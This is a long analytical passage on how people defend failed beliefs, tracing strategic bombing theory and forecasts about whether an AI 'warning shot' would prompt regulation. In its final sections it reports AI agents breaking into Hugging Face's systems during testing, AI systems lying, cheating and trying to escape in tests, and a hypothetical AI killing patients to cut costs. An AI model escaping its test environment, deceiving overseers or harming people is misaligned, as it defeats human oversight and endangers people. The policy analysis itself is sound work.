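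Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that people revised their views more readily about the physical world because such beliefs matter less to their sense of who they are. But no participant's self-image depended on Tom W.'s career. It seems more likely that extra facts are easier to fit into a person's life story than into an account of a physical event. The task also encouraged invention by asking participants for a theory connecting the report to the outcome. Still, the experiment shows that people can invent an excuse without having a guilty conscience. The campaigner who says that officials "must have been afraid of falling behind" may be inventing an explanation, as most people do when a story surprises them.

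### A psychological immune system?

The Tom W. result fits Gershman's theory, in which people who reason well can still explain away a great deal. In *Troubles with Bayesianism*, the philosopher Mandelbaum (2018) offers a different explanation for beliefs that matter to us. He thinks that evidence against them is unpleasant, and that we adjust the beliefs to relieve the discomfort. A "psychological immune system" protects the ones we identify with most. In his view, the hardest belief to give up is that we are good, clever and competent, whereas Quine thought it was the truths of logic and arithmetic.

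One of Mandelbaum's examples is August Petermann, a celebrated nineteenth-century German geographer who held that the sea around the North Pole was free of ice in summer. In 1875 two British ships set out to reach the pole. They met solid ice and came home after their crews had suffered from scurvy and snow-blindness. Petermann then argued for his theory more forcefully. When the German government would not pay for another expedition, he persuaded an American newspaper owner and the US Navy to back one, which ended in disaster.

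A Bayesian can explain why Petermann rejected the sailors' report, for example by saying that he trusted his theory more than he trusted them. Mandelbaum's argument depends on a stranger case, in which people accept evidence against a belief and then hold the belief more strongly. No choice of priors allows this, because Bayes's rule requires anyone who agrees that a fact counts against a claim to lower the claim's probability.

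Mandelbaum finds such a case in an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Batson published in 1975. Participants read an invented news story about scholars who had found letters proving that the people who wrote the New Testament were frauds. Christians who thought the story was true came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the son of God, while those who thought it was false did not change their belief.

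This puts a lot of weight on one experiment. Haydar (2025) points out in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* that the group consisted of twelve girls from a single youth programme in New Jersey, and that nobody has properly repeated the result. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and found it on none of them.

Haydar also questions a famous 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and both groups reported becoming more extreme. Later studies found this effect only when researchers asked people afterwards how their views had changed, and not when they measured those views before and after. Other researchers paid people small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and strong partisans gave more moderate answers. Some of what looks like protecting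 a belief may therefore be showing loyalty to a group. This matters for strategies because officials can keep defending one in public long after they have privately stopped believing in it.

To explain Batson's result, Haydar suggests that people judge a claim from a small sample of the evidence they know, and that the sample favours evidence they have used before. A person could then sincerely accept a new fact and still fail to draw on it when an old belief comes up. This is an auxiliary assumption that saves the Bayesian view from an awkward result, so we should ask the same questions about it as about the campaigner's. It does seem to yield a new prediction, that the old belief should weaken as the new evidence becomes familiar. Haydar asks how long that would take but does not answer.

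Mandelbaum's theory is at least as flexible. It explains why people keep a trivial belief (changing it is not worth the trouble) and why they strengthen an important one (it is under threat). Haydar objects that the theory does not specify when the psychological immune system switches on, and that people plainly do revise both kinds of belief. Mandelbaum allows that beliefs remote from the self may follow other rules, perhaps Bayesian ones. Unless someone measures beforehand how much a belief matters to its holder, defenders of the theory could use that concession to explain away any result.

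### What would separate the two accounts?

An experiment could vary how much people have at stake while keeping the evidence the same. Researchers could randomly assign participants either to choose and publicly defend a strategy or only to study it. All participants would first estimate the probability of the core claim, of each auxiliary assumption, and of a failure if the core claim were true and if it were false. Then they would all learn that the strategy had failed.

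If people are Bayesians, both those who defended the strategy and those who studied it should change their views as much as their own earlier figures require. If Mandelbaum is right, the defenders should change theirs less than that, and those who identify most with the strategy should fall furthest short or even become more confident. Paying people for accurate answers given in private would show how much of the difference was due to loyalty. Asking again a month later, after some participants had gone over the new evidence repeatedly, would test Haydar's suggestion.

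Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs comes closest to this design. But he did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and the hedgehogs may have been slow to change their minds about everything, including matters in which they had no stake.

### Fame, peers and careers

Organisations might also keep a failed strategy because it pays for staff, attracts donors or makes careers, but the studies support this only indirectly. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a discussion of Tetlock's data on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that better-known experts made slightly worse forecasts. CXO Advisory's summary adds that the media prefer decisive hedgehogs, who stick to one big idea, to foxes, who hedge. If so, hedgehogs can become prominent because producers keep inviting people who sound sure, even if nobody is deliberately protecting the idea. The correlation between fame and worse forecasts was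 mild, though, and it concerns individual commentators rather than ministries or charities. It also doesn't show whether fame makes experts worse or overconfident experts become famous.

For both groups in the AI debate, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be conformity, which could keep a strategy going for years in an organisation where nobody wants to be first to admit a failure. The researchers thought it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence.

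Having a motive to defend a belief does not prove that someone holds it for that reason. An air force whose independence depends on the promise of bombing has an obvious reason to defend that promise, but its officers may also have found the evidence convincing. It would help to know what people outside the air force, with no budget or rank at stake, concluded from the same raids.

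## Strategic bombing: a century of failed predictions and adjustments

In November 1944 the American secretary of war set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to study the raids on Germany, with places for 300 civilians and 850 members of the armed forces. Its staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, where they inspected several hundred factories and towns, questioned thousands of people and searched for records. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints the summary reports.

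Strategic bombing aims to win a war or change an enemy's policy by itself, rather than to help troops on the ground. Its central premise is that bombing an enemy's cities or vital industries makes the enemy give in.

### What the theorists promised

Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921, when European armies were looking for a way to avoid another war in the trenches. *Collections*, a historian's online introduction to strategic airpower, picks out the assumptions that his argument needed:

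- Bombers get past the enemy's defences.
- They find and hit their targets.
- They carry enough explosive to destroy them.
- The destruction breaks civilian morale.

Douhet also assumed that people who want peace can make their government seek it. He expected a terrified population to force an end to the war before its army and navy had mobilised.

American airmen preferred bombing factories to bombing cities. In the 1930s the Air Corps Tactical School taught that an enemy's economy was an "industrial web", and that precise attacks on a few key points would destroy both the ability and the will to fight. This version of the theory replaced the assumption about morale with the assumption that a modern economy cannot work around the loss of a few plants.

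Some of the predictions were exact enough for events to contradict them, as the first test requires. In 1928 Douhet wrote that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month. *Air Force Strategic Bombing and Its Counterpoints* (Trimble, 2018) reports that the American general Ira Eaker expected well-flown formations to lose no more than 5% of their aircraft over Germany. The Allied leaders at Casablanca in January 1943 were vaguer. They told the bomber forces to undermine German morale until the capacity for armed resistance was "fatally weakened", but set no date and gave no measure of morale.

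Douhet's and Eaker's predictions failed. German aircraft dropped about 40,000 tons on London during the Blitz, 133 times Douhet's figure, and Britain fought on. In August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, and 36 (18%) did not return. In a second raid in October, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers (27%). Over the whole war, only about 20% of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

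After Schweinfurt, American commanders stopped assuming that bombers could defend themselves, and waited for fighters with enough range to escort them. This was a good adjustment because it implied that deep raids could resume with bearable losses, and they did. It also had a benefit that the theorists had not planned for. When German fighters came up to attack the bombers, the escorts shot them down, and by the spring of 1944 the German air force could no longer put up effective opposition. German generals told the survey that they had only 80 working aircraft with which to oppose the D-Day landings. But the escorts repaired only the assumption that bombers could reach their targets, and left open whether Germany would give in once they did.

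### Morale fell and Germany fought on

The raids killed about 300,000 German civilians and made 7.5 million people homeless. The survey found that morale had suffered badly. Germans had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and would have voted to leave the war long before the surrender if they had been allowed to. But Germany was a police state, and most of them kept going to work.

So Douhet was partly right about bombing's effect on morale but wrong about what lower morale would lead to. Some of his critics go too far the other way, as when *Collections* says several times that bombing hardened the will to resist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bogus Charges Against Airpower* (2002) quotes the survey's finding that bombing "did little to stiffen resistance", and that defeatism was more common among people who had been through raids than among those who had not. Germans talking to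 the victors had reason to play down their earlier loyalty, but this does not explain the difference, because people from undamaged towns had the same reason.

Blaming the police state is a fair adjustment because it implies a testable prediction, that bombing should work better on a democracy. Britain was a democracy, and it did not give in when it was bombed. This is a weak test, though, because the Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe, and London was hit with a tiny fraction of that amount.

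Some well-informed Germans had also thought that bombing might work. After British raids destroyed about a third of Hamburg's houses in the summer of 1943, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that more such attacks might bring the war to a rapid end. The British went on to destroy one large city after another, but none of the later raids had the same effect. When a strategy's failure surprises even the enemy's ministers, it is reasonable to suspect an auxiliary assumption before the strategy itself. The Allied governments, however, had been more cautious than their airmen and had always planned to win by invading.

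### Ball bearings, aircraft and oil

Early results went against the industrial version of the theory. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from the Schweinfurt area, and a month after the first raid, output there was down to 35% of its earlier level. But the Germans used up stocks, redesigned equipment and moved machines elsewhere, and the survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. Despite attacks on aircraft factories, the German air force accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, partly because the economy had begun the war with so much spare capacity.

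In May 1944 the Americans turned to bombing the plants that made synthetic oil. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. Workers kept repairing Leuna, the largest plant, but the bombers attacked it 22 times, and it ran at an average of 9% of capacity from the first attack to the last. Early in 1945 the Germans gathered 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Russians, but the tanks could not move for lack of fuel. Raids on railways were even more damaging. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944 and 214,000 in the first days of March 1945.

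The excuse that airmen had chosen the wrong targets was therefore productive. It led them to predict, correctly, that losing oil and transport would hurt Germany more than losing finished goods. But fuel ran short while large armies were attacking Germany from both sides. Both the industrial web theory and the theory that governments surrender only when their armies can no longer fight would lead us to expect Germany to weaken, so we can't tell from the oil raids which theory correctly explains why it did.

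The survey also judged that the Allies would have seriously damaged German war production if they had attacked power stations, which were few, fragile and slow to repair. American air forces later attacked power stations in Korea and Vietnam. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, writes that these campaigns failed, and that advocates won approval for another in Iraq in 1990 partly because American defence experts had forgotten the failures. North Korea and North Vietnam got most of their weapons from abroad, so a shortage of electricity was never likely to stop them. The failures may therefore not count against the survey's prediction about Germany, but the reason for them makes the decision to repeat the attacks harder to defend.

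### Was it too little, too late?

Defenders of air power have a better case than the production figures suggest. *Bogus Charges Against Airpower* points out that 85% of American bombs on Germany fell after D-Day, so it is unfair to judge the campaign by German output in 1943. Speer reported that in 1944 German factories produced 35% fewer tanks and 31% fewer aircraft than planned. Some 4.5 million people, a fifth of the workforce, were repairing damage, moving factories, replacing lost goods or running air defences. Three-quarters of Germany's 88-millimetre guns, which were excellent against tanks, were assigned to air defence. The article adds that nobody concludes the Allied armies achieved nothing, even though the German army grew from 120 divisions to 318 while fighting them.

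All this is good evidence that bombing helped to win the war. The core claim is stronger, and supporters have sometimes confused the two. The survey concluded that Allied air power was "decisive" in western Europe, but this conclusion covered defeating the U-boats, protecting the invasion and supporting troops in battle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) used the word in its headline for the survey's report. Air power can be decisive in that sense even if no government ever surrenders to bombing.

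According to the survey, Germany would also have had to stop fighting within a few months even without an invasion of its homeland. Nobody can check this, and it resembles the "nearly right" defence that Tetlock heard from forecasters. In *Summing Up*, one of the bombing's planners admits that he and his colleagues are "undoubtedly biased" when they assess it. Still, "too little, too late" implies the new prediction that another country would surrender if the Allies bombed it heavily enough before invading.

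Japan is the best case for the view that bombing can make a country surrender before its army is defeated. Nearly all the bombs that fell on Japan fell after 9 March 1945, and Japan surrendered that August with no foreign troops on its main islands. Two former prime ministers credited the surrender to the B-29 bombers. According to intercepted messages, Japan's leaders had even been hoping for an invasion, because they expected American losses to win them better terms. They had 900,000 men waiting on Kyushu, so it is hard to say that their army had already lost.

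However, American submarines had cut off Japan's supplies, and the Soviet Union joined the war on 8 August, between the two atomic bombs. The leaders' explanations were also convenient for them. The chief cabinet secretary called the atomic bomb "a good excuse" because it meant nobody had to blame the military. Trimble reports that most historians think the atomic bombs hastened the end, and *Collections* warns that any simple account of the surrender is almost certainly wrong. At most, Japan supports a much narrower claim than Douhet's, that bombing can force a surrender when the enemy is already under blockade and the bombs are nuclear.

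### Korea and Vietnam

In 1950 American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's industry, and the war went on for three more years. Curtis LeMay, who ran the American nuclear bomber force, said afterwards that "we never did hit a strategic target". He had a point, because the factories that supplied the North Korean army were in China and the Soviet Union. But if a country's industry stops counting as a strategic target once destroying it has failed to end the war, no bombing campaign can refute the theory that destroying strategic targets ends wars.

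Many airmen believed that they could have won quickly if politicians had let them follow their doctrine. This claim is testable in principle, but no American government was going to test it by bombing China or the Soviet Union. Blaming political limits also concedes that the strategy does not suit the wars its supporters are likely to fight. Anyone choosing a strategy needs to know whether it will work under the political limits that will apply.

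From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a gradually escalating campaign called Rolling Thunder. It dropped 643,000 tons of bombs, but the North kept fighting in the South. Supporters of the bombing blamed the list of forbidden targets and the slow escalation. This time their explanation was tested. In 1972 the United States bombed the North again, in two campaigns called Linebacker, and the North returned to negotiations and halted its operations against the South for several years. The complaint that Rolling Thunder had been too gradual seemed to have led to a successful prediction.

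### Pape's rival theory

The political scientist Robert Pape explains the difference in another way. He studies coercion, which he defines as changing what a state does by changing what it stands to gain or lose. Pape argues that coercion in conventional wars works by *denial*, which means convincing a government that it cannot get what it wants by fighting on. Most people had assumed that bombing coerces by *punishment*, which means hurting civilians until the government gives way. On Pape's view, bombers should attack whatever the enemy's military plan depends on.

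In the 1960s North Vietnam relied on guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to stop. In 1972 it sent a large conventional army into the South, which American aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together. Pape notes in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) that the 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage than the earlier campaign. The two campaigns hit nearly the same military targets, and American determination had, if anything, declined. Bombing was more effective in 1972 because the North had changed its way of fighting.

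The third test requires comparisons like this one, where the theories predict different outcomes. Anyone who thinks that punishment works should have expected the more destructive campaign to succeed. Someone who blames gradualism can reply that a short, heavy shock matters more than the total damage, which is consistent with the figures. The United States also demanded less in 1972. It got a pause, and the North conquered the South three years later. A smaller demand is easier to meet whatever the bombs hit, so denial may not explain all of the difference.

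In a wider study of 40 air campaigns from the First World War to 1991, Pape found that denial usually explained the successes and that punishment worked rarely, if ever. According to the military affairs website War on the Rocks, critics found his four types of attack (punishment, risk, denial and decapitation, or killing the enemy's leaders) too mechanistic. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critique that shares its title with Pape's book, argues that strategic bombing can be effective, and that denial is hard to achieve with aircraft alone or against a nuclear power. Pape agrees that denial is difficult, and thinks that even when coercion works, it is seldom much quicker or cheaper than winning the war outright.

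### What precision weapons changed

During the Vietnam War, American engineers began to build bombs that could hit a particular bridge or building. For fifty years, defenders of air power had blamed its failures partly on inaccuracy. The auxiliary assumption that bombs would hit their targets had indeed been false, and precision weapons made it largely true.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, an American colonel, John Warden, proposed bombing Iraq's leaders, communications and key infrastructure, and predicted that this would paralyse the state. This new prediction failed. According to a study for the US Defense Department, which *Collections* quotes, the air forces made more than 580 strikes on Iraqi communications, but Baghdad could still launch missiles and order an organised withdrawal from Kuwait. A shortage of bombs doesn't explain the failure, because the air forces worked through their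 whole list of strategic targets and moved on to the Iraqi army.

Air strikes were extremely effective against the Iraqi army. By Pape's figures, six weeks of them killed more than 30,000 soldiers, led another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment behind the front. He argues that precision matters most against targets like these. Before the 1970s, air forces could rarely hit a tank, although they could always wreck a city or a power station with enough ordinary bombs.

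The failure of Warden's plan should trouble a believer more than the failures of 1943, because as aircraft and bombs improve, it becomes harder to blame a failure on the bombers' inability to destroy their targets. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the core claim a probability of 0.7, and that sceptics had expected the enemy to hold out in both wars. If the bombers of 1943 had only a 0.2 chance of reaching, hitting and destroying their targets, the enemy's refusal to give in lowers the probability of the core claim to about 0.65. If the chance in 1991 was 0.8, the same refusal lowers it from 0.7 to about 0.32.

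Kosovo is the hardest case for Pape. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks, and its leader, Slobodan Milošević, gave up control of the province without a ground battle against NATO. *Collections* attributes the surrender to damage to property owned by Milošević's powerful supporters and to his lack of allies abroad. Pape concedes that Kosovo may be the one case in a century when punishing civilians had a coercive effect. But he thinks Milošević more likely surrendered because he feared an invasion, since NATO had placed more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was widening roads in Albania to supply an attack. Both explanations fit the surrender, so it does not help us choose between them.

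We should hold Pape's theory to the same tests. If the mere threat of invasion counts as denial, the theory can explain almost any surrender made with an army nearby. A government that gave in to the bombing of its cities or economy when nobody could attack it on land would count against it. The theory has also had some success with wars fought after Pape's book was published. In October 2001 American aircraft spent a month attacking the Taliban's leadership in Afghanistan, with little result. In November they began to bomb the front lines while local allies attacked on the ground, and the lines collapsed within days. In 2003 three days of "shock and awe" bombing failed to make Iraq's leaders surrender, and a combined air and ground attack then took Baghdad. Both wars were conquests, though, so they are better evidence about how to defeat an army than about how to persuade a government to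 give in.

### Why the claim survived

Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. If bombing can win wars alone, a country needs a separate air force with a large budget, and *Collections* argues that careers in Britain and the United States came to depend on believing that it can. But *Bogus Charges Against Airpower* points out that bombardment and air force subjects took up only 18% of classes at the Air Corps Tactical School in 1935, and that heavy bombers made up only 374 of the 20,914 aircraft that the Air Corps bought in the two years after September 1939. People's opinions also don't follow their employers' interests as closely as the explanation requires. The civilians who ran the survey called air power decisive, while Trimble was a major on the US Air Force's headquarters staff when he blamed it for clinging to strategic bombing until at least the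 1970s.

Real improvements also protected the claim from refutation, because people who saw them succeed had some reason to expect that the next one would bring a surrender. Escorts, attacks on oil and railways, and precision weapons were all productive adjustments, but they made aircraft better at weakening armed forces, as Pape's theory predicts. The requests for more bombs, faster escalation and fewer restrictions defended the core claim itself, and these adjustments have produced little evidence for it apart from the disputed cases of Japan, Vietnam in 1972 and Kosovo. By 1965, after the bombing of Germany and Korea, a government that expected bombing alone to change an enemy's mind needed a better reason than the hope of carrying it out better than before.

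## What people predicted about AI warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI have argued since at least 2022 about whether a disaster or a frightening demonstration would make governments restrain it. Many of them stated their expectations before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of them now call that incident a warning shot.

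### Four forecasts

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post from 2022, makes the boldest forecast, that AI research would nearly shut down if people could blame an AI company for a disaster as deadly as COVID-19. Its precedent is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. Activists had said for years that nuclear power was unsafe, and nuclear scientists had replied that a meltdown was impossible. Nobody could show that the accident had killed anyone, but according to the post, it led to rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build.

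The post compares the likely aftermath of a warning shot to that of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States invaded the wrong country but also gave its security agencies far more money and power. Some readers thought that predicting even such a flawed response was too confident. One expected strong rules after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones more likely. Another pointed out that the rules on nuclear power did not apply to the military. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on selling powerful chips to the public while the big laboratories carried on.

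COVID-19 led others to expect that an AI disaster would change little. They pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal to study them. Few laboratories do this, often with public money, and the sceptics see almost no benefit in it. The pandemic killed millions of people, and nobody could rule out that it had started in a laboratory. The sceptics argued in 2022 that if governments would not ban such research even then, they would not restrain AI, where the profits are enormous and the dangers are harder to see. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems have already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and that humanity's response was "a collective shrug".

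Some people expected AI companies to develop surprising capabilities well before anyone built an AI as capable as a human, and to demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who would then help bring in regulation. In 2022 a sceptic asked them how such a demonstration would lead the world's governments to block dangerous AI together, when governments had not banned gain-of-function research despite many frightening demonstrations and proposals for regulation. In the campaigner's terms, A1, A2 and A4 seem to have held in that case, which leaves C, A3 and A5 in doubt.

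One reply was that nobody could be expected to answer the question so precisely. In 1945 nobody could have explained exactly how governments would avoid a nuclear war, and some of the cleverest people who tried were wrong. That is a fair excuse for not having a detailed model, but it is also a reason not to be confident. Another reply was that the United States had already stopped selling advanced AI chips to China, at great cost, and had done nothing comparable about virus research. This shows that American officials take AI seriously, but they were trying to stay ahead of a rival, so it is better evidence that A3 is false than that a demonstration would lead to restraint.

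Some campaigners for a pause in AI development take a third view, that a disaster helps only if the public already knows how to interpret it. They imagine an AI system that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths will reduce costs and suffering. The news comes from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and some of the rest are arguing about whether the patients should have been kept alive.

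A fourth forecast, from August 2026, is that governments could act without any disaster. It rests partly on how quickly concern about AI had grown that year, and on the chance that job losses would turn voters against the technology. The main argument is that AI, unlike earlier dangers, could kill the politicians too, and that once they understand this, they should treat it like a possible war with a rival power. The forecast's example is that governments understood nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but the governments that first understood the bomb hurried to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the details.

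These forecasts differ most clearly on what would follow a disaster that everyone blames on AI, in a country where nobody has prepared the public. Only the first forecast predicts strict limits in that case. To distinguish the second from the third, we would need a similar disaster in a country where campaigners had prepared the public.

Three Mile Island and COVID-19, the two favourite examples, do not separate the forecasts well. Three Mile Island fits the first forecast, but also the third, because activists had been warning about reactors for years and a film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up had opened twelve days earlier. COVID-19 fits the second, but also the third if we say that nobody had taught the public to see a pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Because the third forecast fits both cases so easily, its proponents need to specify in advance how much preparation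 is enough. Otherwise they can explain any failure by saying the public wasn't ready, just as supporters of air power could say they needed more bombs.

### Explaining the response to COVID-19

The sceptics can reasonably claim to have passed the first test. By their own account, they said in early 2021 that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, it would not manage the harder task of restraining AI. No ban followed, and people who still expected governments to respond to an AI disaster gave four main explanations for why.

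| Explanation | What it implies | Can anyone test it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic was natural, or most people thought so | Governments act more firmly after man-made disasters | Yes, by comparing natural and man-made disasters |
| There was no company to blame | They act more firmly when a company is at fault | Yes, by comparing man-made disasters with and without a guilty company |
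| The advisers who wanted a ban were too junior | They will do better once they hold senior posts | Yes, but waiting for the next pandemic could take decades |
| Governments are good at some tasks and bad at others | Nothing, until someone says which tasks | Not in this form |

The first explanation depends on what people believed about the virus's origin, which scientists still dispute. If this explanation is right, people who think the virus escaped from a laboratory should favor restricting such research more than people who think it came from animals. A survey could check this, but the subject has become so political that party loyalty might explain much of any difference.

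The second explanation is easy to confuse with the first, because a natural disaster seldom has a company to blame. The two differ on Chernobyl, where a Soviet state reactor exploded in 1986. There was no company to blame, yet governments agreed two treaties within five months. The history of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, also fits the second explanation poorly. Their manufacturers were an obvious target, but they lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. A company that people can blame can often afford lobbyists, so its involvement can undermine A5 even as it supports A2.

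The third explanation is plausible because people do learn how to influence governments. Campaigners for more housing in California achieved little at first, but began to win major changes in the law about a decade later. But an adviser's seniority may matter less than the sceptics' opponents hope. Researchers could test this without waiting for another pandemic by comparing government departments that already have senior advisers worried about a danger with departments that do not.

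The last explanation is surely true, and it is a good reason not to conclude too much from one case. People on both sides therefore looked for more cases. One suggestion was that governments can easily ban things few people want, such as human cloning or chemical weapons, which armies had found less useful than they expected. That would make the campaigner's task harder, because many people want AI. But hardly anyone wants gain-of-function research, so by this account it should have been easy to ban.

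Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful example. Few states built them, although many had reasons to want them. But both superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, and they could pressure the smaller states that relied on them for protection. A similar agreement on AI would have to bind the leading countries themselves.

All four explanations are a much better defence of the core claim for people who had these doubts before the pandemic than for people who thought of them afterwards.

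Some people answered that warning shots were always supposed to influence researchers and AI companies, not governments. These groups would study the accident, as investigators do after a plane crash, and make their systems safer. This is a different prediction and needs its own test. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking pipe. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually cannot find the cause inside the model, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

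### Is a warning shot one by definition?

The writer Gwern objected to the term "warning shot" in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024). Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had prompted the objection by threatening users. Some people found the threats alarming, while others found them funny because a chatbot could not carry them out, and a Microsoft executive treated them as a bug to fix. Gwern concluded that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". On this view, people who say they will take a danger seriously after a warning shot have not said what evidence would convince them.

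Gwern argues that a warning shot, by definition, does no serious harm, so anyone can take the lack of harm as reassurance. Commanders almost used nuclear weapons several times during the Cold War. Some people infer that we were lucky, and others that the danger was never very great. Investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions regularly find a series of earlier faults that people had come to accept because nothing bad had followed. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance. An OpenAI employee described something similar after the Hugging Face incident, saying that it looked like a big warning shot to outsiders but that models had broken out of their test environments before.

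The circularity can make the campaigner's claim true by definition. If "warning shot" means an event that makes people act, then warning shots always make people act, and an accident that changes nothing doesn't count as one. Appeals to "real" deterrence work the same way. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a question on a prediction market, uses a definition of this kind. It requires a single event that makes more than two leading AI organisations change direction sharply and put much more effort into alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. This definition is fine for a market where traders bet on whether anything will have that effect by a fixed date, but using it to argue that warning shots work would be circular.

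The remedy is to define the event without mentioning the response. In the discussion under *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, one sceptic defines a warning shot as an event in which people perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. Such an event can happen without changing anything. But this definition still includes part of the theory, because it counts only disasters that people already blame on AI. It would therefore leave A2 untested and exclude the hospital deaths from the record.

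Gwern also claims that there will be no warning shots, but a flaw in how people use the term doesn't show that. Three Mile Island released very little radiation, yet it changed American policy. A near miss can alarm people or reassure them, and we have to look at what they did afterward to know which.

The Hugging Face incident divided people much as Gwern expected. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggested in July 2026 that people who had been waiting for something to actually happen could now join in planning a response. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the lesson was about self-serving hype, which steers regulators towards the wrong remedies, not about AI going rogue. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) said that letters from American officials were signs that the incident might finally count as one. It added that nothing about the incident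 was particularly new, and that the previous nine months had been full of "would-be" warning shots, a usage that makes whether an event counts as a warning shot depend on the official response.

Klonick's view also bears on A3. An official who accepts it could take the incident very seriously but respond by investigating how one company secured its tests or what it told the public, rather than by restraining AI development.

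### Four earlier emergencies

A better way to find out what makes a shock effective is to compare several. One comparison covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19, and asks which of them led to international agreements. It identifies five conditions that seem to help:

- An institution already exists that can bring governments together and has the necessary expertise.
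- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' political interests point the same way.
- A solution is ready.

| Event | What helped | What was missing | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A clear cause and an existing nuclear agency | Harm abroad, and any obvious need for a treaty | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | All five conditions | Nothing on the list | Two treaties within five months |
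| Ozone hole, 1985 | All five conditions by 1987 | Nothing on the list | The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | A world health agency and obvious harm everywhere | An agreed cause and shared political interests | A treaty in 2025, without the United States or any direct means of enforcement |

The details make the list more convincing. The Soviet Union said nothing about Chernobyl at first, and the outside world found out because workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency could then draft treaties quickly because both Cold War blocs belonged to it and trusted its experts. Two chemists had described the danger to the ozone layer in 1974. By the time scientists discovered the hole eleven years later, the United Nations had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont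 had found profitable substitutes for CFCs.

But five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the comparison covers only four events. The two successes had all five conditions, and the two disappointments each lacked at least two. So we can't tell whether every condition is necessary or whether one or two of them account for most of the difference in outcomes. The list also came from the cases it explains, and Lakatos would want to see it succeed with other cases.

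The 2011 Fukushima accident is one candidate. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the atomic agency still existed, but governments agreed only a non-binding plan. A supporter of the list could say that less harm crossed Japan's borders, or that the Chernobyl treaties had already filled the most obvious gaps. Either explanation may be right, but Fukushima counts as a success for the list only if someone could score the five conditions without knowing the outcome.

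Shared political interests are the hardest condition to score fairly. Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation, and observers in 1985 might well have predicted that it would oppose a strong ozone treaty. It supported one, partly because the secretary of state found the science convincing and American industry had changed sides. If our only evidence that politics was favourable is that the treaty passed, the condition explains no more than the campaigner's "political will" does.

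The comparison is also about treaties, so it counts Three Mile Island as a disappointment, while the 2022 post counts the same accident as the best example of success. Both are right about their own question, because the accident changed American rules but produced no treaty. After Chernobyl, though, nuclear operators around the world copied an inspection scheme that the American industry had set up because of Three Mile Island. The Chernobyl treaties, which count as a success, obliged governments to report accidents and help one another, but did not limit nuclear power. A campaigner who hopes for binding limits on AI development therefore might not get them from a similar success.

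### Eight criteria for an AI incident

In 2026 a group that wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI proposed a longer list, designed for AI in particular. To work, they wrote, an event must meet eight criteria:

1. It is likely enough to happen.
2. It happens while there is still time to respond.
3. It makes a strong impression.
4. It is sudden, so that people do not get used to it by degrees.
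5. It surprises the people whose minds it is supposed to change.
6. They blame it on AI.
7. It makes them hostile to further AI development, and not keener on it.
8. A suitable policy is ready, with supporters in a position to promote it.

The third and fourth criteria spell out A1, and the sixth, seventh and eighth correspond roughly to A2, A3 and A4. The first two concern whether a useful warning arrives, which the campaigner assumed. No separate criterion covers A5, so an event could meet all eight and still fail because a legislature blocked the bill.

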